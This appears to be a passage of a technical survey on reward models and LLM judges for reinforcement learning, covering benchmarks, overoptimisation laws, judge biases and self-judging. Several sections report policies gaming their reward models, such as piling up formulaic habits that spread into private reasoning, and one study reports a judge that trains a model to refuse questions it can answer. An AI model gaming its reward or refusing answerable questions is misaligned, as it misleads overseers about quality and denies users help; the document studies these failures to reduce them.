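The largest standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averages 73.8. The 1.7-billion-parameter version averages 75.2, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version averages 70.9, nearly matching Skywork's previous 27-billion-parameter model.

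Data quality mattered more than volume in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In an early run, they trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the data they had at the time, and beat the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for those who followed the full protocol with outside tools. Swapping the labels on discarded pairs and training on them also helped, which suggests that many public preference labels are wrong. An experimental model that includes such pairs averages 88.6.

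The base model still strongly affects the score. When trained on the same data, a model built on Qwen3 8B averages 79.3, which is 6.5 points below the Llama version.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, which is saturated. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The table gives mid-2025 results for two scalar models and two prompted language models.

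| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B (scalar) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

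Scalar reward models are best at spotting unsafe or off-topic responses and worst at judging whether a response follows precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", which a program could check perfectly.

The "Ties" column, which matters directly for GRPO, tests models on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A model that scores "red" well above "green" will push the policy towards "red" for no reason. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model scores only 34 on Ties, so the smallest models may add a good deal of arbitrary preference to the reward.

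A scalar model also scores a response in a single pass, without reasoning through it first. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a scorer can pick the objectively correct response from a difficult pair, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 75.5 on reasoning and 78.6 on coding. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 89.8 and 100 at its highest effort setting. On knowledge questions, the scalar model did better, scoring 76.6 to o3-mini's 67.5. This is roughly what we would expect if a single pass is enough to recall a fact but not to check a derivation.

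Progress since then has been modest. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the year-old Skywork model averages 85.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 83.8 for a 32-billion-parameter judge that scores with rubrics. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still listed Skywork's models at the top of its table for RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style. In July, *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) jointly trained a language model that writes out reasoning and a scalar model that then gives the score. The result matches or beats models of 27 to 70 billion parameters on two benchmarks, though the competitors used different data and base models. It also loses the main compute saving of a scalar model, which normally generates no text.

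These figures describe fixed sets of responses, so they are an imperfect guide to how a model will perform as a reward in training. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that scalar models in particular lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data. Training a policy causes such differences.

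### Overoptimisation

The classic measurements of this problem, made in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 generation, are now dated. Human labels at the necessary scale were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which the researchers trained and tested proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A response that fooled the gold model therefore counted as good, even if a person would have judged it bad.

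They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

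The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast overoptimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. The divergence there is d² = 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The gain falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only the reward would miss the decline.

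Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it also predicted results with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary random noise in the proxy can't produce the decline in quality they saw. Suppose a proxy's score were true quality plus independent random noise with the same variance. A response that scored two points above average would then be, on average, only one point better. The proxy would show twice the real gain, but a higher score would still mean a better response on average. The errors must therefore be related to what the policy is doing, as they would be if the proxy is least reliable on the unusual responses that optimisation produces. Pan and colleagues add that scores can change substantially after small rewordings, because each new wording is an input that the reward model has probably never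 seen.

Larger proxies and more data raised peak quality. Below about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was barely better than chance. Collecting four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. This last result is only partly reassuring, because both policies are tiny by current standards.

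Later work has confirmed the shape of the curve in settings that Gao and colleagues did not cover. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Overoptimization evidently comes from learning on limited preference data, with or without a separate reward model.

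In 2026, Aouad and colleagues accounted for the effect of data size, which the 2022 work had not done. Their law relates the safe amount of drift to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also tested it with realistic noise, and it held almost as well with 34% of the labels reversed as with perfect labels. However, their experiments used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, with another reward model as the gold standard, so no one has yet tested the law against human preferences or in an actual training run.

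In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used actual training runs and outside benchmarks. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and short-story writing. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from readers' preferences. On both tasks, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, so four years of better models have not removed this pattern. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

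### Length, formatting and flattery

People often prefer detailed, well-laid-out and polite answers, and often with good reason. But the loss doesn't let a reward model distinguish the cases where they have a good reason from those where they prefer such answers out of habit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most preferred responses in the data are detailed or polite, training will make the model give more weight to detail and politeness on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant.

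RM-Bench measures part of this. As *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it, each of its 1,327 items has three good and three bad responses, which differ in length, formatting and style as well as in substance. On the easy level the good response is also the more elaborate one. On the hard level the bad response is longer or more heavily formatted, so a model that goes by appearance will choose it. These are scores from the table in *Patterning in Practice*, where guessing would give 50:

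| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 performs below chance when style and substance conflict. A policy trained on its scores is therefore rewarded for padding and decorating its responses.

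Neither RM-Bench nor RewardBench 2 measures flattery separately, and the claim that scalar reward models favor it rests here on the argument about polite tone, not on a score. The worry is still reasonable, because annotators who like being agreed with will pass that preference on to the reward model.

Some of the habits that a reward model reinforces are too odd for anyone to have built a test for them. In the counselling runs of Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In the writing runs, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model scores one reply at a time, so it cannot penalise a habit that is harmless in a single reply but tiresome across many. The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end, 59% of the reasoning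 traces for stories included the name of the internet forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%.

### Remedies

Better preference data has the clearest effect on bias in a fixed test. Of the two models in the table built on Llama 3.1 8B, the newer one was trained on a much larger and cleaner dataset and scores 37 points higher on the hard level. Small models benefit less. The 0.6-billion-parameter version was trained on the same 26 million pairs but still scores close to chance when style is misleading.

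Length correction subtracts a term for length from the reward, so that a response can't score higher just by being longer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that it changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less drift, relied more on length. Correcting for length presumably leads the policy to exploit another easy feature instead.

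An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, so that a response is less likely to earn a high reward because one model overrates it. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Models trained on the same preferences are likely to share some errors, and an ensemble does not protect against errors that all its members share.

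Retraining the reward model on fresh rollouts targets its blind spots directly. To correct the bad habits that had emerged in counselling, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs, each contrasting a high-scoring reply that had none of those habits with a reply that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits that emerged were new. They retrained the reward model only once, before a fresh run. Retraining repeatedly during the run, as DeepSeek did for *DeepSeekMath*, might work better, but the result suggests that a reward model has more exploitable flaws than one round of corrections can fix.

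The method that Baldo and colleagues propose leaves the reward model as it is and adds penalties while training goes on. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for habits that the reward seems to be encouraging. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the list, and the reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

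A penalty leaves the list once no rollout triggers it. The benchmark scores were as follows.

| Task and reward | Peak | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak as well as softening the decline, so they did more than stopping early would have. In counselling, the largest gain was in a rating of whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so it might favour text that avoids the faults it had identified. But with a different grader, Kimi K3, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, a slightly larger gap than with GLM 5.2.

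Even so, both penalised runs ended a little below their peaks, and the method can act on a habit only after it has begun to spread. DeepSeek went further and dropped scalar reward models for its V4 model. Baldo and colleagues defend keeping them, arguing that a list of criteria rewards only what its writers thought to include, while preferences can capture qualities that nobody has managed to write down. But their fix requires a language model to read and assess every rollout, which is most of what a generative judge does.

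## Generative judges

A generative judge can work through a problem in a written assessment, often called a critique, before giving a score or verdict. A developer can also change the judging criteria by editing a prompt, without new preference data. But a generative judge uses much more compute per response than a scalar reward model, and the evidence that written reasoning improves rewards is mixed.

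### One judgement from start to finish

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt for a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt contains a question and two responses, labelled A and B. The judge first classifies the question as reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and then checks both responses against its solution. For a chat question, it writes criteria suited to that question, weights them, explains the weights and compares the responses on each criterion. In both cases, it ends with the letter of its chosen response in a fixed format.

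*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* includes a question about the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and debts from the American war. Response B mostly blames Louis XVI for being a weak leader. A judge following the RM-R1 prompt would probably classify the question as chat. It might weight accuracy at 50%, coverage at 30% and clarity at 20%, write that B exaggerates the role of one man, and finish with the letter A. A program then extracts the letter and discards the rest, so the critique affects the policy only through that letter. If both responses were rollouts, A might receive a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.

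A judge's verdict can be unreadable if the judge doesn't follow the required format. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models as judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Three small models gave a readable verdict only 63% to 74% of the time.

### Scores, comparisons and rankings

A judge can score one response at a time, compare two, or rank a whole group. A score can serve directly as the reward. If four rollouts score 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of ten, GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. But a judge given only one response has nothing to compare it with, and on a ten-point scale many rollouts will tie. Comparing two responses makes small differences easier to detect, but the verdict doesn't show whether either response is good. Ranking a group covers every rollout in one call, but the judge has to evaluate all of them at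 once.

Judges also tend to pick a winner where people see a tie, which adds noise to training. In *PRIMEAPE*, human annotators called 72% of pairs a tie on truthfulness and 43% a tie on relevance, while the judges declared ties far less often.

Some early generative judges scored solutions without generating any text. In the simplest version from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the model received a problem and a solution, followed by a question asking whether the answer was correct. The score was the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the next token. This takes only one forward pass, as with a scalar reward model.

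Most current judges reason before giving a verdict, which makes the probability of the verdict much less informative. Once a model has written three paragraphs in favour of response A, it will name A with near certainty, even if the two responses were close in quality. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, identify this as one reason judges that rank responses well have been disappointing as rewards.

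### How DeepSeek trained a judge

Any capable language model can act as a judge if prompted. Developers improve a judge by training it to imitate a stronger model's judgements, or by using reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that match known preferences. The second method is a form of RLVR, since a program can check whether the verdict matches the known preference.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes criteria for each question, called principles, critiques each response against them, and gives it a score from 1 to 10. An early experiment showed why the model needed training to write principles. On a hard set of chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct scores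 raised its accuracy to 77.8%. Gemma 2 27B, which the researchers later trained, improved from 59.1% to 68.0% with the filtered principles. Part of the gain comes from the filter's use of the correct answers to the test items.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote several judgements for each item and learned to imitate the correct ones. The researchers dropped items that it always got right. For some items they also told it which response was best, but the resulting critiques sometimes left out the reasoning needed to identify that response. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the judgement scored the best response above all the others and −1 otherwise, including when there was a tie for first place.

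The trained judge can then vote by scoring the same responses several times, with their order shuffled, and a program adds up the scores. Suppose three judgements give response A scores of 7, 8 and 6, and response B scores of 7, 6 and 7. One is a tie and the other two disagree, but A wins by 21 to 20 in total. A separate scalar model, trained to predict whether a judgement is correct, can also be used to keep only the more reliable half of the votes.

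The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with two scalar models that DeepSeek built on the same 27-billion-parameter base with compatible data. The pairwise model takes in two responses at once.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Scalar, pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
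| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With a single judgement, DeepSeek-GRM scores about one point higher overall than the Bradley–Terry model, almost entirely because of RMB. On PPE Correctness, whose tasks have checkable answers, the Bradley–Terry model is 7 points ahead, and it stays ahead even when DeepSeek-GRM uses 32 filtered votes. This is surprising because writing out reasoning should help most on such tasks. The principles do contribute, since the overall score fell to 67.5 without them. All of these tests used fixed responses, and Liu and colleagues left training a policy with the judge to future work.

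### RM-R1 and the value of reasoning

The RM-R1 judges put more emphasis on long reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the judge's full ability, while imitation alone made it overfit to patterns in the examples, so they used both. They first trained the judges built from ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen models to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, and then trained them with GRPO on rewards of +1 and −1.

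The best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model tested, which had 70 billion parameters. The whole lead came from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 scored 83.9 to the scalar model's 70.9; the scalar model was slightly ahead on the other two. RM-R1 was especially strong on RM-Bench's mathematics problems, scoring 91.8 against a previous best of 73. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 soon beat RM-R1 on RM-Bench, averaging about 93 without generating any text.

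### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the French Revolution example, a real generative judge and the human annotator both preferred response A. The annotator preferred it because response B was historically inaccurate, but the judge wrote that both responses were factually correct and that A was better structured. Rewarding the judge for the right verdict also reinforces this bad critique.

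Generative judges often reach a correct verdict through flawed reasoning, because there are only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time. This is less common in mathematics, where a wrong derivation rarely leads to the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones and found flawed critiques with correct verdicts in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also used to compare the critiques, and it agreed with hand labels on 45 of 49 test cases. The figures may be somewhat too high, since a judge's critique can give a good reason that the human annotator didn't mention.

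Training a judge only on its final verdict can make its reasoning worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges that give a verdict on each criterion before the final one. Reinforcement learning on the final verdict raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had apparently learned to pick a winner and then give verdicts on the criteria to match.

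The remedy uses a second model that sees the two responses and one criterion, but neither the other criteria nor the judge's final choice. The judge earns extra reward when its verdict on a criterion agrees with the second model's. Training also uses reference lists to steer the judge towards good criteria. With both additions, accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8% and accuracy of the final verdict to 76.7%. Policies trained on this judge's preferences also won more comparisons on two chat benchmarks.

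Other methods use human critiques, which are expensive, to supervise the judge's critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a bonus when the judge's verdict is right and its critique makes the same main points as the human one. It trains a scalar model to predict the bonus where no human critique exists. Asking another language model whether a critique is sound worked much less well. GPT-5 mini got 24 of the 49 test cases right without seeing the human critique, compared with 42 when it could see it.

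Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques for 12,000 of 60,000 training pairs. From these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then marks each point in the judge's critique as correct, missing or wrong, and the critique's score is

score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

With three points correct, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The marks also help when every judgement in a group is wrong, a case from which the judge would normally learn nothing. The judge gets back one of its failed critiques with the marks, but without the right verdict, and tries again. If it gets the verdict right this time, the new judgement replaces the old one. The method beat verdict-only training and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* on seven benchmarks.

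A convincing critique is poor evidence of a correct verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues took critiques that judges had written for verdicts that disagreed with the human label, and showed them to people who had not seen the responses. These readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the critiques and the human one from 2%. Asking for critiques also didn't reliably improve the verdicts. Critiques raised the average agreement score by 1.4 points when the judge assessed all criteria in one call, mostly by helping weak models produce readable verdicts, but lowered the score by 1.5 points when the judge assessed each criterion separately.

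### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before choosing between two stories and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed test. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies, with the judge choosing between two new stories at each step. The judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

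When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961 Elo points, a rating based on wins in head-to-head comparisons. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an earlier version of the reasoning judge, from before the judge's specialist training, was at 542. Some partly trained reasoning judges also gave better rewards than the finished judges, although the finished judges were more accurate.

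This result is a reason for caution about choosing judges by their test scores, but it doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm. The immediate judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so they differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The "gold" evaluator that rated the policies also answered immediately, so it may have favored the same kinds of responses as the immediate judges. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

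### Turning comparisons into rewards

GRPO needs one number per rollout, but a comparison produces one verdict about two responses. The usual workaround is to compare each rollout with one reference response and use the probability of the winning letter as the reward. As described above, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1 after reasoning. Even without reasoning, it measures the judge's confidence, which may have little to do with how much better the response is.

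Wang and colleagues instead count how many comparisons each rollout wins. One version compares it with the other rollouts in its group, and the other compares it with a fixed set of anchor responses from a reference policy. If four rollouts beat 4, 3, 1 and 0 of four anchors, their advantages are about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so a small difference in quality produces a smaller update than a large one.

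Comparisons among rollouts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each rollout then has one win, so the wins don't rank them. To resolve this, the judge repeats each comparison several times, and a program drops the verdicts with the weakest support until the rest give a consistent order. Anchors avoid the problem because rollouts are never compared with each other.

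The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 8B policy that reasons before responding, trained with reward models of the same size.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge, token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Judge, wins against other rollouts | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
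| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Judge, anchors with 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The judge is hardly better than the scalar model when used through token probabilities, and it is worse on two benchmarks. Counting wins instead gives a clear improvement on all four. Language models grade the three chat benchmarks and could share the judge's preferences, but MATH-500, which has known answers, shows a similar gain. The comparison with the scalar model is less controlled, because the judge was also trained on human-written explanations that the scalar model never saw.

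Wang and colleagues present anchors as the option that takes less compute, but this depends on the group size. Comparing eight rollouts with each other takes 28 comparisons, while comparing them with eight anchors takes 64. With 64 rollouts, the figures are 2,016 and 512. Taking eight votes per comparison multiplies either figure by eight. Stability is probably the more important advantage, because beating six anchors means the same thing throughout training. However, a policy that learned to beat every anchor would stop improving, so a long run might need new ones.

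### Measured biases

**Position.** Many judges favour a response because of where it appears. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, swapping the two responses left the verdict unchanged in only 65% of cases on average. The judges chose whichever response came first in both orders 15% of the time, and whichever came second 4% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first in both orders in 46% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that judges chose by position in 24% to 53% of forced choices between summaries, depending on the judge.

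The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the responses. The model chose the response shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the response shown first in both orders for one.

According to Pan and colleagues, the order of the responses affects a judge's verdict most when they are close in quality, as rollouts from the same policy often are. Judging both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts helps, but doubles the compute needed for judging. Developers can also reward the judge for consistency during its own training, though this is easy to get wrong. Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct verdicts whenever the judge was right in both orders. The bonus applied to every correct verdict in a group at once, so GRPO cancelled it when dividing by the group's standard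 deviation.

Ten of the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response more often than people did. On average, judges chose it 65% of the time and people 60%. For judgments of overall quality, the gap grew to 9 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared when the lengths were similar. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap.

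**Self-preference.** *PRIMEAPE* also tested twelve pairings of a judge with a model from the same family. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model by 5 to 11 points more than expected. The effect was strongest on subjective criteria such as naturalness. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs most when they recognised them, especially in coding tasks.

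GRPO cancels any bonus that the judge gives equally to every rollout, so self-preference affects training only if the bonus is larger for rollouts that sound more like the judge. In that case, the policy will drift towards the judge's style.

**Overconfidence.** Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to judge 350 difficult pairs and state how confident they were. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 50% of the pairs, with a gap of 39 points. The best of the 14, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77%, with a gap of 12 points. These models are now old, but a developer who plans to keep only confident verdicts should measure this gap for their own judge.

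Using several judges has limited benefit because they make many of the same mistakes. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other more than with people, and on 9% of comparisons all five gave the same wrong verdict. Their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best single judge. Judges from different developers agreed about as often as judges from the same family. Only one person labelled each pair, so some verdicts counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

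### Letting the policy judge itself

The policy itself can be the judge, as it is in some training at DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This avoids running a second model. It may also let the judge improve along with the policy, since models that reason better also tend to judge better, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models for reasoning. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own responses as when models of up to 30 billion parameters judged them.

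A policy can also learn from a stronger model how to judge responses. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a 1.4-billion-parameter policy agreed with a strong external judge on about 89% of its own responses in safety tests after roughly 100 training steps. When it chose the best of eight responses, 98.2% of its choices were safe, compared with 99.4% for a model 86 times larger.

Perhaps the best argument for self-judging is that a policy learns little from what an outside judge knows. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, over 814 runs, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Even policies trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model could be by sampling 32 answers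 and abstaining where they disagreed most. The grader's knowledge led to about one extra corrected answer in a hundred.

A judge that rejects most correct answers in one category of question can train a model to refuse that category. One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. It could still produce the answers, and got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". In a separate test with a more lenient grader, changing only the twelve verdicts from accept to reject raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem, and it also occurred when the verdicts came from a majority vote of five judges.

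Yue and Vance then trained the policy without a judge. They rewarded it for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and for abstaining where those samples disagreed. On new questions, this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, on a 100-point scale, and the policies refused only about 10% of the questions about former-state capitals they had known. But the task suits this method unusually well, because the policy mainly has to learn when it is unsure, and short answers, unlike essays, can easily be scored by majority vote.

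*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) reports that training often became unstable when the reward was the raw score from a frozen copy of the policy. A few high-scoring responses dominated the updates, and the policy soon settled on whatever the copy scored highly. The paper instead uses the copy's score to adjust a reward based on agreement among the policy's answers. Judging with a copy also gives up the benefit of a larger judge. Raychev and colleagues found that, among judges that answered immediately, larger ones trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

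A more serious worry is that if the policy has learned something false, its copy probably has too, and will give the error full reward. Using a different model as the judge only partly reduces this risk. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that larger or more varied judges don't fix the problem when finding a plausible answer is easier than checking one. It recommends that the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, much as RM-R1 does on reasoning questions. This protects against persuasive wrong answers only if the judge can answer the question correctly or the developer can give it a correct answer.

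## Judging against a reference answer

When the developer has the correct answer, a judge only has to decide whether the response reaches the same answer, without solving the problem itself. A judge is useful here when the answer can be worded in too many ways for a program to recognise.

One college exam question asks what view Laozi expresses in a passage about knowing the world without leaving home. The reference answer is that he "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". If the policy outputs that people can gain knowledge without practical experience, a program that compares strings finds almost no words in common and returns 0. A language model given the question, the reference answer and the response can recognise that both answers make the same claim and return 1. Another question in the same collection, about a retaining wall, has the answer "2.67; 1.73", which a program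 can check.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, compared with 45.4% of questions across many subjects. A developer who kept only the rule-checkable questions would lose more than half of the multi-subject material, though the figures would differ for other datasets.

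### A 7B policy trained with a 7B judge

Su and colleagues took 638,000 college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, removed the multiple-choice options and trained models to answer in their own words. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and outputs yes or no without writing any reasoning.

They first checked whether such verdicts can be trusted. On 500 answers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders 92.9% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2%. Because most answers were wrong, two graders could agree often just by rejecting most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

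κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the 2026 conference version, the two models had a kappa of 0.83 with people and more than 0.85 with each other. Agreement was weakest in applied sciences, which includes medicine, where Qwen's kappa was 0.73. The reference answers were short, averaging about four words for the multi-subject questions and 30 to 50 for a separate set of school mathematics problems. The result may therefore not hold for long answers.

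To make a smaller judge, Su and colleagues collected 160,000 responses from a policy during training, had the 72-billion-parameter model label them, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the labels. Either judge can return a plain yes or no, or a soft score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, the soft score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. These probabilities are informative because the judge hasn't first written out reasoning that commits it to a verdict. The table shows the percentage of 6,000 test questions that a 7-billion-parameter policy answered correctly after training with each reward. Before training, the policy answered 15.0% correctly. REINFORCE and RLOO are alternatives to GRPO.

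| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 72B judge, yes or no | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
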